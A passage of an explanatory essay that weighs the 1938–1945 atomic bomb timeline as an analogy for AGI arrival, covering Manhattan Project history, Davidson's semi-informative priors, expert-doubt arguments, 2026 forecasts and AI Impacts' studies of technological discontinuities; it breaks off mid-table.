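# The atomic bomb timeline as an analogy for AGI: forecasts and calls for a crash programme

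## The bomb's timeline, 1938–1945, and why people compare it with AGI

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, six years and seven months after two chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei can split. Writers on artificial intelligence often look to those years for clues about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though some definitions are stricter than others. Unlike a program that only plays chess, an AGI could learn chess and also draft a contract or plan an experiment, about as well as people who do those things for a living.

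People draw three arguments about AGI from this history. The first is that AGI may come soon, because physicists went from a puzzling laboratory result to a working weapon in under seven years. The second is that it may come as a sudden jump, because the bomb released vastly more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. The third is that a government could speed it up with a crash programme, a project that spends very heavily to reach a technical goal years sooner, as the American government did with the bomb.

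### Fission and the chain reaction

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle found inside atoms, can split into two roughly equal pieces. Physicists call this fission. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass becomes energy according to Einstein's equation E = mc². That energy is enormous for a single atom but too small for a person to notice. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes that a useful release of energy is more than 10²⁰ times what one fission produces.

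A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two, and each can split another nucleus, which makes a chain reaction possible. If both do, the number of fissions doubles at every step. After 80 doublings it reaches 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. A reactor holds the reaction steady to produce heat, while a bomb lets it keep growing.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the explosive chain reaction a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so engineers have to separate them by their tiny difference in weight, and the process is slow and extremely expensive. Alternatively, a reactor can turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. Because plutonium is a different element, it can be extracted chemically.

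### From Szilard to the Trinity test

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew of a process that could sustain one. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic scientist of the day, told a meeting that anyone who expected power from the atom was talking moonshine. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, was irritated when he read the newspaper report. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he realised that an element that gave out two neutrons for each one it absorbed could release energy on an industrial scale. Historians usually date this to 12 September 1933, but Szilard told the story in two versions, and the BBC's *A Point of View* puts it in October.

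He had not found such an element. The patent he filed in 1934 focused on reactions in beryllium and carbon that would not have worked, so a physicist could reasonably dismiss it at the time. That same year Enrico Fermi's team in Italy split uranium without realising it, believing they had made new, heavier elements. The mistake went uncorrected for about four years. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had worked out that the uranium nuclei had split.

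Once physicists knew about fission, the idea of a chain reaction came easily. Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each thought of it independently, all within about a week. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published measurements showing that uranium gives off enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. The main dates after that come from the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, except the date of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which comes from the memorandum itself.

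| Date | Event | Time from the discovery of fission |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 1933 | Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction | 5 years 3 months before |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | – |
| 2 August 1939 | Albert Einstein, with Szilard's help, writes to President Roosevelt that uranium research might lead to powerful bombs | 7 months |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls write their memorandum for the British government | 1 year 3 months |
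| 24 February 1941 | Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identifies plutonium | 2 years 2 months |
| 13 August 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District to build the bomb | 3 years 8 months |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team runs the first reactor, under a sports grandstand in Chicago | 4 years |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists explode a plutonium bomb in the Trinity test, in New Mexico | 6 years 7 months |

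The Frisch–Peierls memorandum of March 1940 is the least famous entry in the timeline and one of the most important. Whether a bomb was practical depended on the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will keep a chain reaction going. An estimate published in France in May 1939 put it at 44 tons, or 13 tons with a shell around it to reflect neutrons back, which was too heavy for any aircraft to carry. Frisch and Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, instead calculated the critical mass for nearly pure uranium-235 split by fast neutrons, and got a pound or two. Their memorandum described a "super-bomb" with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a physicist's reworking of the calculation, finds that their critical mass was far too low but their analysis was fundamentally sound. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima carried 64 kilograms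 of enriched uranium. Even so, the memorandum gave the British government a reason to set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, to find out whether a bomb was practical.

### A slow half and a fast half

Ord divides the six and a half years of the American effort into half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment.

The minor commitment began when Roosevelt answered Einstein's letter by appointing a Uranium Committee, which first met in October 1939. The first federal money, only $6,000, followed in February 1940. Private foundations paid for most of the work, which was done in university laboratories. The Americans went two years without considering a bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that would explode properly, until the British told them about it. Britain's MAUD report of July 1941 concluded that ten kilograms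 of uranium-235 would make a bomb, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in about two years.

Accounts differ on how that report led the US government to act. In the Department of Energy's official history, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant received a draft in July 1941 and went to work at once. Ord credits Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, who flew to the US to ask why nobody had replied and learned that the head of the Uranium Committee had filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. In October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible on research, and in January 1942, with the country at war, he approved going further.

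According to the Department of Energy's history, a project that once had "too little money and no deadlines" had a clear goal and plenty of money by the spring, and was short only of time. In May its leaders could not tell which of four ways of making bomb material would work best, so they recommended pushing all four toward full production. General Leslie Groves took charge of the project in September.

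The break is clearer in the spending than in the dates. Ord reports that the United States spent $1.8 billion on the bomb in the last three years, over a hundred times the $15 million it spent in the three before. Just over half of the total was spent in 1944 alone, when spending peaked at about 0.4% of the country's GDP and the project employed about 125,000 people.

Those sums are a poor measure of progress. In the cheap years, scientists found out which form of uranium splits most readily, realised that a bomb needed fast neutrons, discovered plutonium, and designed a reactor that would run on natural uranium. In the expensive years, most of the money went on factories. Separating uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while all the scientific work took 8%. Ord distinguishes "insight", where a few very able people can produce sudden advances, from "grind", where more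 money and labour bring steady progress, and warns that dollar figures understate the difficulty of insight. More money could not have hired many more first-rate physicists in 1940, because there were few of them.

The relevant years depend on the argument. People who argue that AGI may come soon use the whole interval from the discovery of fission to the first bomb test, and they need to identify what in AI corresponds to fission. Those calling for a crash programme rely on the three years after September 1942, when the people in charge already knew roughly what they wanted to build.

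### Analogy as evidence, analogy as a source of questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes analogies that aid discovery from analogies that support a conclusion. In the standard form of the second kind, two cases are known to be alike in certain respects and the first has a further feature, so the second probably has it too. If the bomb is the first case, AGI is the second, and the further feature is arrival within seven years of the key discovery, this becomes an argument that AGI is near.

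Arguments by analogy vary greatly in strength. The encyclopedia's example of a weak one comes from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785 he observed that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on their axes, and in some cases have moons, and he thought it not unreasonable that they were also inhabited. These similarities were real, but most had little to do with whether anything lives on a planet.

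The same test applies to the bomb. In the 1940s, as now, scientists were alarmed by their own work, governments were rivals, and spending reached a scale nobody had planned. These similarities support a forecast only if they are also the reasons the bomb was built quickly. The known differences between the two periods count against the forecast.

Someone who uses the bomb's history as a source of questions only has to find something worth checking. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Roberto Tallarita (2026) uses Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to ask why scientists kept building something they thought could wipe out humanity, and why people might do the same with superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence. That is a good question, and 1945 is a sensible place to look. But Tallarita also concludes that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is feasible, because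 some of the dynamics are the same. This conclusion uses the bomb as evidence, and readers may question how much a single case can support.

Ord reasons the same way about espionage. Soviet spies obtained the key ideas of the British and American programmes roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He argues that a leading AI developer should therefore expect only a short lead over its rivals and cannot put off safety work until just before it reaches AGI. He acknowledges the objection that only the Soviets spied so well, perhaps for reasons peculiar to the time, but guesses, reasonably, that spying will continue to work.

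*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), retells an exchange between Szilard's friend Isidor Rabi and Fermi. Fermi said "Nuts!" when asked about a chain reaction, but it turned out he meant a chance of about 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if one may die of it. The site's moral is that people can sometimes see a drastic technology coming, and that a renowned expert's first reaction is a poor guide to it. A single case is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often, because writers remember Szilard for having been right, and nobody keeps a list of the confident inventors whom experts correctly dismissed.

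Ord's study opens by asking readers to treat the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and not as a map, a caution that many who borrow from the study leave out. He notes that the world of 2022 was not on the brink of total war, that the new technologies are not weapons, and that companies may do the work that governments did in the 1940s. Chance also played enough of a part that events might have gone differently even under identical conditions. He closes by warning against overfitting to one case and recommends studying others, including radar, the sequencing of the human genome, and less dramatic cases such as semiconductors, where progress came in small steps from many places.

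He also hoped that AI would avoid an arms race. Four years later, the historian Adam Tooze, writing in Caixin, called the nuclear arms race the most popular historical analogy for competition in AI (*不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”*, "No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", 2026). He noted that the White House had tied its own AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. Tooze thinks the comparison is unhelpful because it flatters the present, giving it urgency and drama but also a kind of reassurance. Rebecca Gibbons, in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), also argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

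*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the fullest survey of how researchers use the comparison, is more favourable. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Several of them study the years between the discovery of fission and the first test, which Hatz describes as an implicit analogy for a time when researchers expect far more powerful AI soon. Critics of the comparison usually object that AI is software and hard to detect, that it has uses all over the economy, and that private firms lead its development. Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy in these works do not require the two technologies to be much alike. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and cite the sweeping plans for international control that governments seriously discussed in the 1940s to argue that equally bold proposals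 for AI deserve a hearing.

The reply works well for governance, but it gives less support to the three arguments about timing, jumps and crash programmes, because none of the uses Hatz describes is a forecast. Her selection also somewhat favours the comparison, because she excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case and works that made no recommendations for AI. Such works seem the most likely to reject the comparison altogether. The review does note the most obvious difficulty, which is that only one atomic bomb project succeeded during the war, and there is no way to observe how long the work would have taken without it.

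## What the interval says about when AGI will arrive

The argument that AGI is near starts from how quickly the atomic bomb was built. Some technologies arrive within a few years of the discovery that makes them possible. On this argument, AI has already had its discovery, so AGI is probably years rather than decades away.

The first premise is true but too weak to support the conclusion. The bomb shows that some technologies arrive quickly, but a forecaster also needs to know how many do, and whether AGI resembles those or the slow ones. Forecasters usually approach this with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new case to help predict it. The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened within that set. For instance, someone planning a railway tunnel can check how long the last fifty tunnels took before trusting the engineers' schedule.

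On its own, the bomb is a reference class of one. It also belongs to several larger classes, such as wartime weapons, nuclear technologies, giant government projects and inventions that followed a surprise in basic physics. These classes have different base rates, so the forecast depends largely on which one the forecaster picks.

The second premise is harder to test, because AI researchers do not agree on what the discovery was.

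### Where to start the clock

At least three events could serve as the starting point for AGI. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computing power. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table adds each interval that ended with the Trinity test to each of these dates. The resulting dates illustrate the problem and are not any forecaster's predictions.

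| Interval before the Trinity test | From the transformer (June 2017) | From scaling laws (January 2020) | From ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea: 11 years 10 months | April 2029 | November 2031 | September 2034 |
| Discovery of fission: 6 years 7 months | January 2024 | August 2026 | June 2029 |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum: 5 years 4 months | October 2022 | May 2025 | March 2028 |
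| Manhattan Engineer District: 2 years 11 months | May 2020 | December 2022 | October 2025 |

The predicted date for AGI depends on the chosen starting point. Counting from fission, as the argument does, gives January 2024, August 2026 or June 2029. The first and last are almost five and a half years apart, nearly as long as the interval itself. The table's twelve dates run from May 2020 to September 2034, and seven had passed by December 2026. Counting from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, would have put AGI in 1963.

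A defender of the argument can fairly reply that most of these pairings make no sense, and that fission should be paired with whichever AI result played the same role. Fission gave physicists a specific process that released energy, and within about four months Joliot-Curie's team had shown that it gave off enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. It is hard to find an AI result that matches this. The transformer paper presented a better way to translate between languages. The scaling laws gave companies a reason to think that a bigger budget would produce a better model, which makes them more like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum than like fission, and the interval from that memorandum, counted from the scaling laws, gives May 2025. ChatGPT was a product whose main effect was to bring in attention and money, which is roughly what Einstein's letter was meant to do.

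AI's equivalent of the discovery of fission may also not have happened yet. Some researchers think AGI needs a breakthrough beyond today's methods, and if they are right, the interval has not begun. Physicists in 1939 had no comparable dispute, because they understood what fission was within weeks of its discovery. AI researchers still disagree about which of their results is the equivalent, and their disagreement is some evidence that it has not been found.

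### Fusion, and the bias in picking a success

People tell the story of the bomb because the project succeeded quickly. Anyone who looks for precedents among famous successes will conclude that technologies arrive quickly, because slow projects are still unfinished and failed ones are mostly forgotten. A fair sample would start from discoveries and follow each one forward, whether or not it led to a working technology.

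The interval from discovery to practical use is much longer for fusion power than for the fission bomb. In 1934, four years before the discovery of fission, Rutherford, Mark Oliphant and Paul Harteck fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in Cambridge. The United States tested a full-scale fusion bomb eighteen years later, in 1952. Governments have funded research into fusion power stations since around the same time, but no company yet sells electricity from one, so the interval for fusion power is at least 92 years. Adding that to the date of the transformer paper gives AGI some time after 2109, while adding the fission interval gives January 2024.

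The two cases also show that the interval after a discovery depends on which result is counted. After the discovery of fission, it took four years to build a reactor, six years and seven months to explode a bomb, and about thirteen years to generate electricity. A power station has to run for decades and sell its electricity, while a bomb has to work only once, for a fraction of a second, at almost any price. AGI looks more like the power station under definitions that include cost.

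### A prior built from many technologies

Tom Davidson tried to avoid relying on a single case in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which he wrote for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has received only yearly figures on the people and computing power devoted to AI, plus the news that AGI has not arrived. The probability this person should assign to AGI arriving by a given year is a prior, a starting estimate that other evidence can raise or lower.

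Davidson starts with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating whether the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Davidson counts 64 failures up to 2020, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of sixteen more failures in a row is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. This leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

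Davidson rejects that answer because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Anyone who knows how ambitious projects usually go would have started much lower. So he replaces Laplace's initial one-half with a smaller number, 1/N, which he calls the first-trial probability. In the version he prefers, after n years of failure, the chance of success is 1/(N + n) in the next year and m/(N + n + m − 1) within the next m years. This gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years. A large N means that AGI looked hard from the beginning, so a few decades without it are unsurprising and barely lower the estimate.

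Almost everything then depends on N, and Davidson uses four reference classes to pin it down.

| Reference class | Chance of AGI in the first year of effort | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 as a conservative estimate, 1/50 as an optimistic one | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
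| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more aggressively 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

From these he derives a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100. His best guess is 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, against roughly 4% in a typical field, so he also counts trials in researcher-years instead of calendar years, which raises the estimate to 8%. Counting them in computing power raises it to 15%. His overall estimate, which includes some weight on AGI being impossible, is 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100. Plausible inputs give anything from 1% to 18% for 2036.

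The bomb figures in this but has little effect. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson's supplement on the first reference class, lists eleven cases in which science or engineering achieved something large. In the fastest, physicists went from not knowing about the strong nuclear force in 1930 to having built the bomb by 1945, a span of 15 years. Working out the basic biology of DNA took 30 years, and steam engines took 148 to go from the first commercial model to supplying most of America's power. The mean is 78 years and the median 75. Going by the dates in the list, removing the bomb would raise the mean only to about 85.

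Davidson counts the bomb's development from 1930 rather than from the discovery of fission, which more than doubles the interval. Some of his end points are just as debatable. Solar power's 136 years end in 2017, when panels supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity, and the computer's 70 years end in 2015, when three billion people were using the internet. Nobody had set either level of use as a goal. With earlier end points, such as the first useful solar panel, the mean interval would be much shorter.

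He acknowledges the opposite problem, that he chose the examples because they had succeeded. The list leaves out failed research programmes, and for all anyone knew in 1956, AGI might have been one of them. He divides his conservative estimate by three to allow for this. The factor of three is a judgement, since nobody has counted the failures, and he calls his central estimates "extremely rough". Still, openly guessing the size of the bias is better than ignoring it, as the fission argument does.

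Treating the bomb as the only precedent means setting N to 8, which gives AGI an even chance of arriving within seven years of the start, about as long as the bomb took. After 64 years of failure, the formula then gives an 18% chance by 2036. If the clock starts in 2017 instead, with nine failures by the end of 2026, the chance over the following ten years is 38%. A forecast based on the bomb alone therefore depends heavily on the starting date, whereas with Davidson's preferred 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 changes the chance by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

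A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a later guide to the model, objects that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and that nobody can sensibly give it a probability. Davidson agrees that research is not literally a series of coin tosses. He argues that the tosses are a convenient way to spread probability over a long and uncertain period, and that his results come from the inputs, not from the tosses. That seems right, but he says he chose the inputs partly by intuition.

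A more serious limitation is that the method deliberately ignores how good AI systems are and how fast they are improving, as Davidson explains in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Since then, AI progress has provided a great deal of evidence for raising his 8%, such as the gold medal AI systems won at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

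### What Rutherford was ruling out

Another argument from the bomb's history, which does not depend on the interval, is that the leading experts dismissed atomic energy shortly before it arrived, so people should not feel reassured when experts call AGI distant. The usual example is Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, though it is less straightforward than it looks.

Rutherford was opening a discussion of atomic transmutation, the changing of one element into another, at the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described splitting lithium, boron and fluorine with a machine they had built to fire protons at atoms. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces the next morning's report in The Times. Rutherford accepted that a collision could release much more energy than the proton carried.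 But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so very few protons hit a nucleus, and the machine uses far more energy than the collisions release. On average, he said, nobody could expect to obtain energy this way. He was right about this method, and no power station uses it.

The sentence people quote goes further. According to The Times, Rutherford went on to call any hope of getting power from "the transformation of the atoms" moonshine, which covers every method, including those nobody had thought of yet. Other reports used the word "moonshine" without mentioning protons. In *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's correspondent reduced the warning to a single line. In New Zealand, where Rutherford was born, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hope of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine.

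A few lines above the warning, Nature's correspondent predicted that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research". A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it, and Szilard saw the opportunity this created. On this reading, Rutherford judged the future by the tool he knew best, although a colleague in his laboratory had discovered a better one, the neutron, a year earlier.

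Rutherford may also have known more than he said. The historian John Jenkin, whom the blog post quotes, argues that Rutherford realised neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect to delay a dreadful weapon for as long as possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* similarly says Rutherford feared that someone might unleash the energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's claim is hard to prove because it concerns a dead man's motives. If it is true, the moonshine remark shows an expert publicly dismissing a technology he saw coming, which is a different reason to be wary of public reassurance than an expert's failure to foresee it.

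Szilard's patent relied on beryllium, which would not have worked. In a recollection on Web of Stories, a contemporary attributes the mistake to inaccurate figures for atomic masses, which made beryllium's last neutron seem unbound. Ord notes that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau independently thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934 but attached little importance to it. In the same year Ida Noddack proposed that nuclei were splitting, but she offered no proof and few people paid attention. Most of the necessary ideas therefore existed by the end of 1934, but none of the people who had them could have said whether a bomb was ten years away or a hundred.

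### How much weight expert doubt deserves

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, uses examples from flight and nuclear fission to argue against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is close. He writes that key technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the people building them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor.

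The Fermi example is weaker than the Wright one because his 90% referred to whether a chain reaction was possible, not how long it would take to achieve. He spent the next few years testing whether it could be done. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying in 1940 that useful nuclear power was fifty years away, but admits that he has lost the source.

Yudkowsky's explanation is more persuasive than his examples. He thinks that when people say a technology is fifty years away, they usually mean that they cannot see how to build it, which feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. They also judge the difficulty by the tools they have, and he compares AI researchers who do this to Rutherford. He is wrong to describe Rutherford as dismissing energy from fission, which nobody discovered until 1938. But Rutherford's error, if he made one, was to reason from proton beams, which supports Yudkowsky's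 point about tools. The date also depends on what the best-informed people know. Anyone outside Fermi's circle could have thought nuclear energy was fifty years away when the reactor was already running in Chicago.

Yudkowsky tested the confidence of AI experts at a conference where most of a distinguished panel agreed that AGI was very far away. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was that a robot could not put away the dishes without breaking them. The other was that AI would not score 80 or 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, where the best result was then 50 to 60%. Within months a new result reached about 70%. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this did not refute the prediction, but he argues that people who cannot say what AI will be unable to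 do in two years should not be sure about what it will be unable to do in ten.

He also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. One group, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave a median of 44 years. Another, asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, gave a median of 121 years. The two questions are close to equivalent, so the 77-year gap suggests that the respondents had no settled view. One commenter partly explains the gap by pointing out that the second group first had to estimate when several particular jobs would be automated, and may have given a later final date to stay consistent. Even so, forecasts that shift by decades when the questionnaire changes are weak evidence.

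The argument depends on how much more often experts call a technology distant when it is far away than when it is near. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they call it distant 95% of the time when it is fifty years away and 70% of the time when it is five years away. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely and then heard an expert say "distant" should raise the probability of fifty years from 50% to only 58%. The expert's doubt is weaker evidence the closer the two percentages are.

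Critics can object, as they can to Szilard's story, that nobody remembers the correct dismissals. One of Davidson's reviewers suggested a reference class of ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, soothsaying and turning lead cheaply into gold. Sceptics have been right about those for thousands of years. Yudkowsky partly concedes the point, noting that people used to say powered flight was decades away when it really was.

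The objection does not defeat his argument, because it requires only that experts' doubt be weak evidence that a technology is far off. The doubt is weak evidence if they would express it whether the technology was near or far. But he cannot tell how weak it is from a few famous mistakes. That depends on how often experts doubt a technology that is about to arrive, and the cases where they saw one coming are rarely retold either. Experts were also too optimistic about the bomb, which the MAUD committee estimated in July 1941 would take two years and which took four.

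Even if experts' doubt is worthless, that is no reason to think AGI is close. Someone who stops listening to the doubters goes back to whatever estimate they held before, which might be Davidson's prior. People who cite Rutherford as a reason to expect AGI soon confuse dismissing evidence against it with having evidence for it.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, discusses the 1939 letter in which Szilard helped to warn the American government. They point out that he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Although he had understood chain reactions before anyone else, he had no way to predict when the weapon would be ready. For the same reason, they refuse to name a year for dangerous AI, and they argue that governments should act without waiting for a date.

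This is hard to reconcile with the argument from the interval, although both come from the same history. Physicists had their enabling discovery in 1939, but even the best-placed person in the world could not have predicted then that a bomb would take six years; that figure is known only in hindsight. If AI has just had its own enabling discovery, forecasters are now in Szilard's position, and the length of his wait does not tell them how long theirs will be.

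### Forecasts in late 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares trace forecasts of AGI on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and score predictions. In 2021 the community expected the first general AI in 2049. The forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. These forecasters were not basing their dates on the time between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the atomic bomb in 1945. That interval is fixed, so it cannot explain why the forecast moved sixteen years earlier.

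The same reasoning applies to Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind. The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) that he expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, which suggests that he is revising his forecast as AI systems become more capable. His proposed test for AGI is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which measures ability rather than the number of years elapsed.

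His colleague Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, went further in November. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), he thinks minimal AGI is more likely than not before 2028 and provisionally puts the chance at 65%. Legg's target may be easier than Davidson's, but their forecasts are still very far apart, since Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036 and Legg gives minimal AGI 65% within about thirteen months. No set of historical intervals could justify so much confidence in so short a period. A forecast like that has to rest on a view of the AI systems themselves.

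Hassabis's two to three years end between late 2028 and late 2029. The bomb analogy matches that forecast if the fission interval is counted from ChatGPT's release, which gives June 2029, near the middle of the range. Counting from the scaling laws gives August 2026, two months before he spoke.

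## Studies of sudden technological jumps

AGI could arrive as a sudden leap or as the last of many small steps. People who expect a leap often point to the first atomic bombs, which released thousands of times more energy for their weight than any earlier explosive. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, tried to measure how large that jump was and how often other technologies have made similar jumps.

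### The size of the bomb's jump

AI Impacts calls a sudden advance a discontinuity and measures its size in years, using the procedure in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Researchers pick a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and collect its record values. They decide what trend the earlier records followed, usually a straight line or an exponential curve, which grows by a constant percentage each year. They then calculate how long that trend would have taken to reach the new record, and subtract the time that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

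Because AI Impacts subtracts the years that actually passed from the years' worth of progress made, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once has no discontinuity. AI Impacts ignores discontinuities of under ten years and calls those of over a hundred years "large". A discontinuity counts as "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new record a real surprise.

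*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) compares explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT needed to match the blast of one unit of mass of the explosive, so TNT scores 1. Grace reports that the factor rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons.

On those round figures, explosives doubled in strength roughly every 500 years, since going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings. The atomic bomb's jump from 2 to 4,500 was log₂(4,500/2), or about 11.1 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the earlier rate.

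AI Impacts gets about 7,000 years because its detailed data show slower progress before the bomb. Gunpowder scores 0.5 in the year 800, and hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the bomb, scores 1.85 in 1942. That is 1.9 doublings in 1,142 years, or one every 605 years. The bomb was 11.2 doublings above hexanitrobenzene, which would take about 6,800 years at that rate.

The bomb was far outside the trend under all the assumptions considered here, but the exact size of the jump means little because it depends on somewhat arbitrary choices. Assuming a straight-line trend would make the jump about 3.8 million years of progress. The factor of 4,500 comes from dividing the blast energy by the weight of the whole bomb. Dividing by the roughly six kilograms of plutonium inside would put the factor in the millions and the jump at over 12,000 years. Leaving out the early gunpowder figure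 would make the jump smaller, but still more than 3,000 years.

The results for cost are very different. AI Impacts examined cost because some theories that predict smooth progress apply more to value for money than to any single physical property. The table gives the estimates from *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
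|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, 1946: cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, 1946: average, including development | $111,000 |
| 3,000 nuclear weapons the US planned in 2013 | $400 |

The average cost per bomb is the cost of the Manhattan Project divided by the nine bombs built by 1946, each with a force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The estimate for the cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote. Just before take-off, an admiral asked Charles Sweeney, the pilot who dropped the Nagasaki bomb, what the bomb had cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million (about $335 million in 2014 money).

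On these figures, early atomic bombs were no cheaper than TNT and may have been ten times as expensive. The comparison somewhat favours TNT, because its price covers only the chemical, while the atomic price covers a finished weapon. AI Impacts concludes that the bomb brought no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, but acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Nuclear weapons did eventually become much cheaper per ton, but the table's only evidence for this is a figure from 67 years later.

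The measure that matters depends on what the buyer needs. Weight mattered a great deal in 1945 because an air force has to carry its bombs, and 20,000 tons of TNT would have needed an enormous fleet. Cost may matter more for AGI. Davidson's definition includes cost, so a first system that could do everything people can, but at ten times the cost, would not qualify. Under that definition, AGI might arrive gradually as prices fell.

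### How often technologies jump

To find out how unusual the bomb was, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples of sudden progress from friends, readers and the public, and offered a bounty for more. By April 2020 it had studied 38 trends in 21 areas, from cotton gins to particle accelerators. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, later updated with these results) lists ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities.

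| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
| Launch of the steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,100 |
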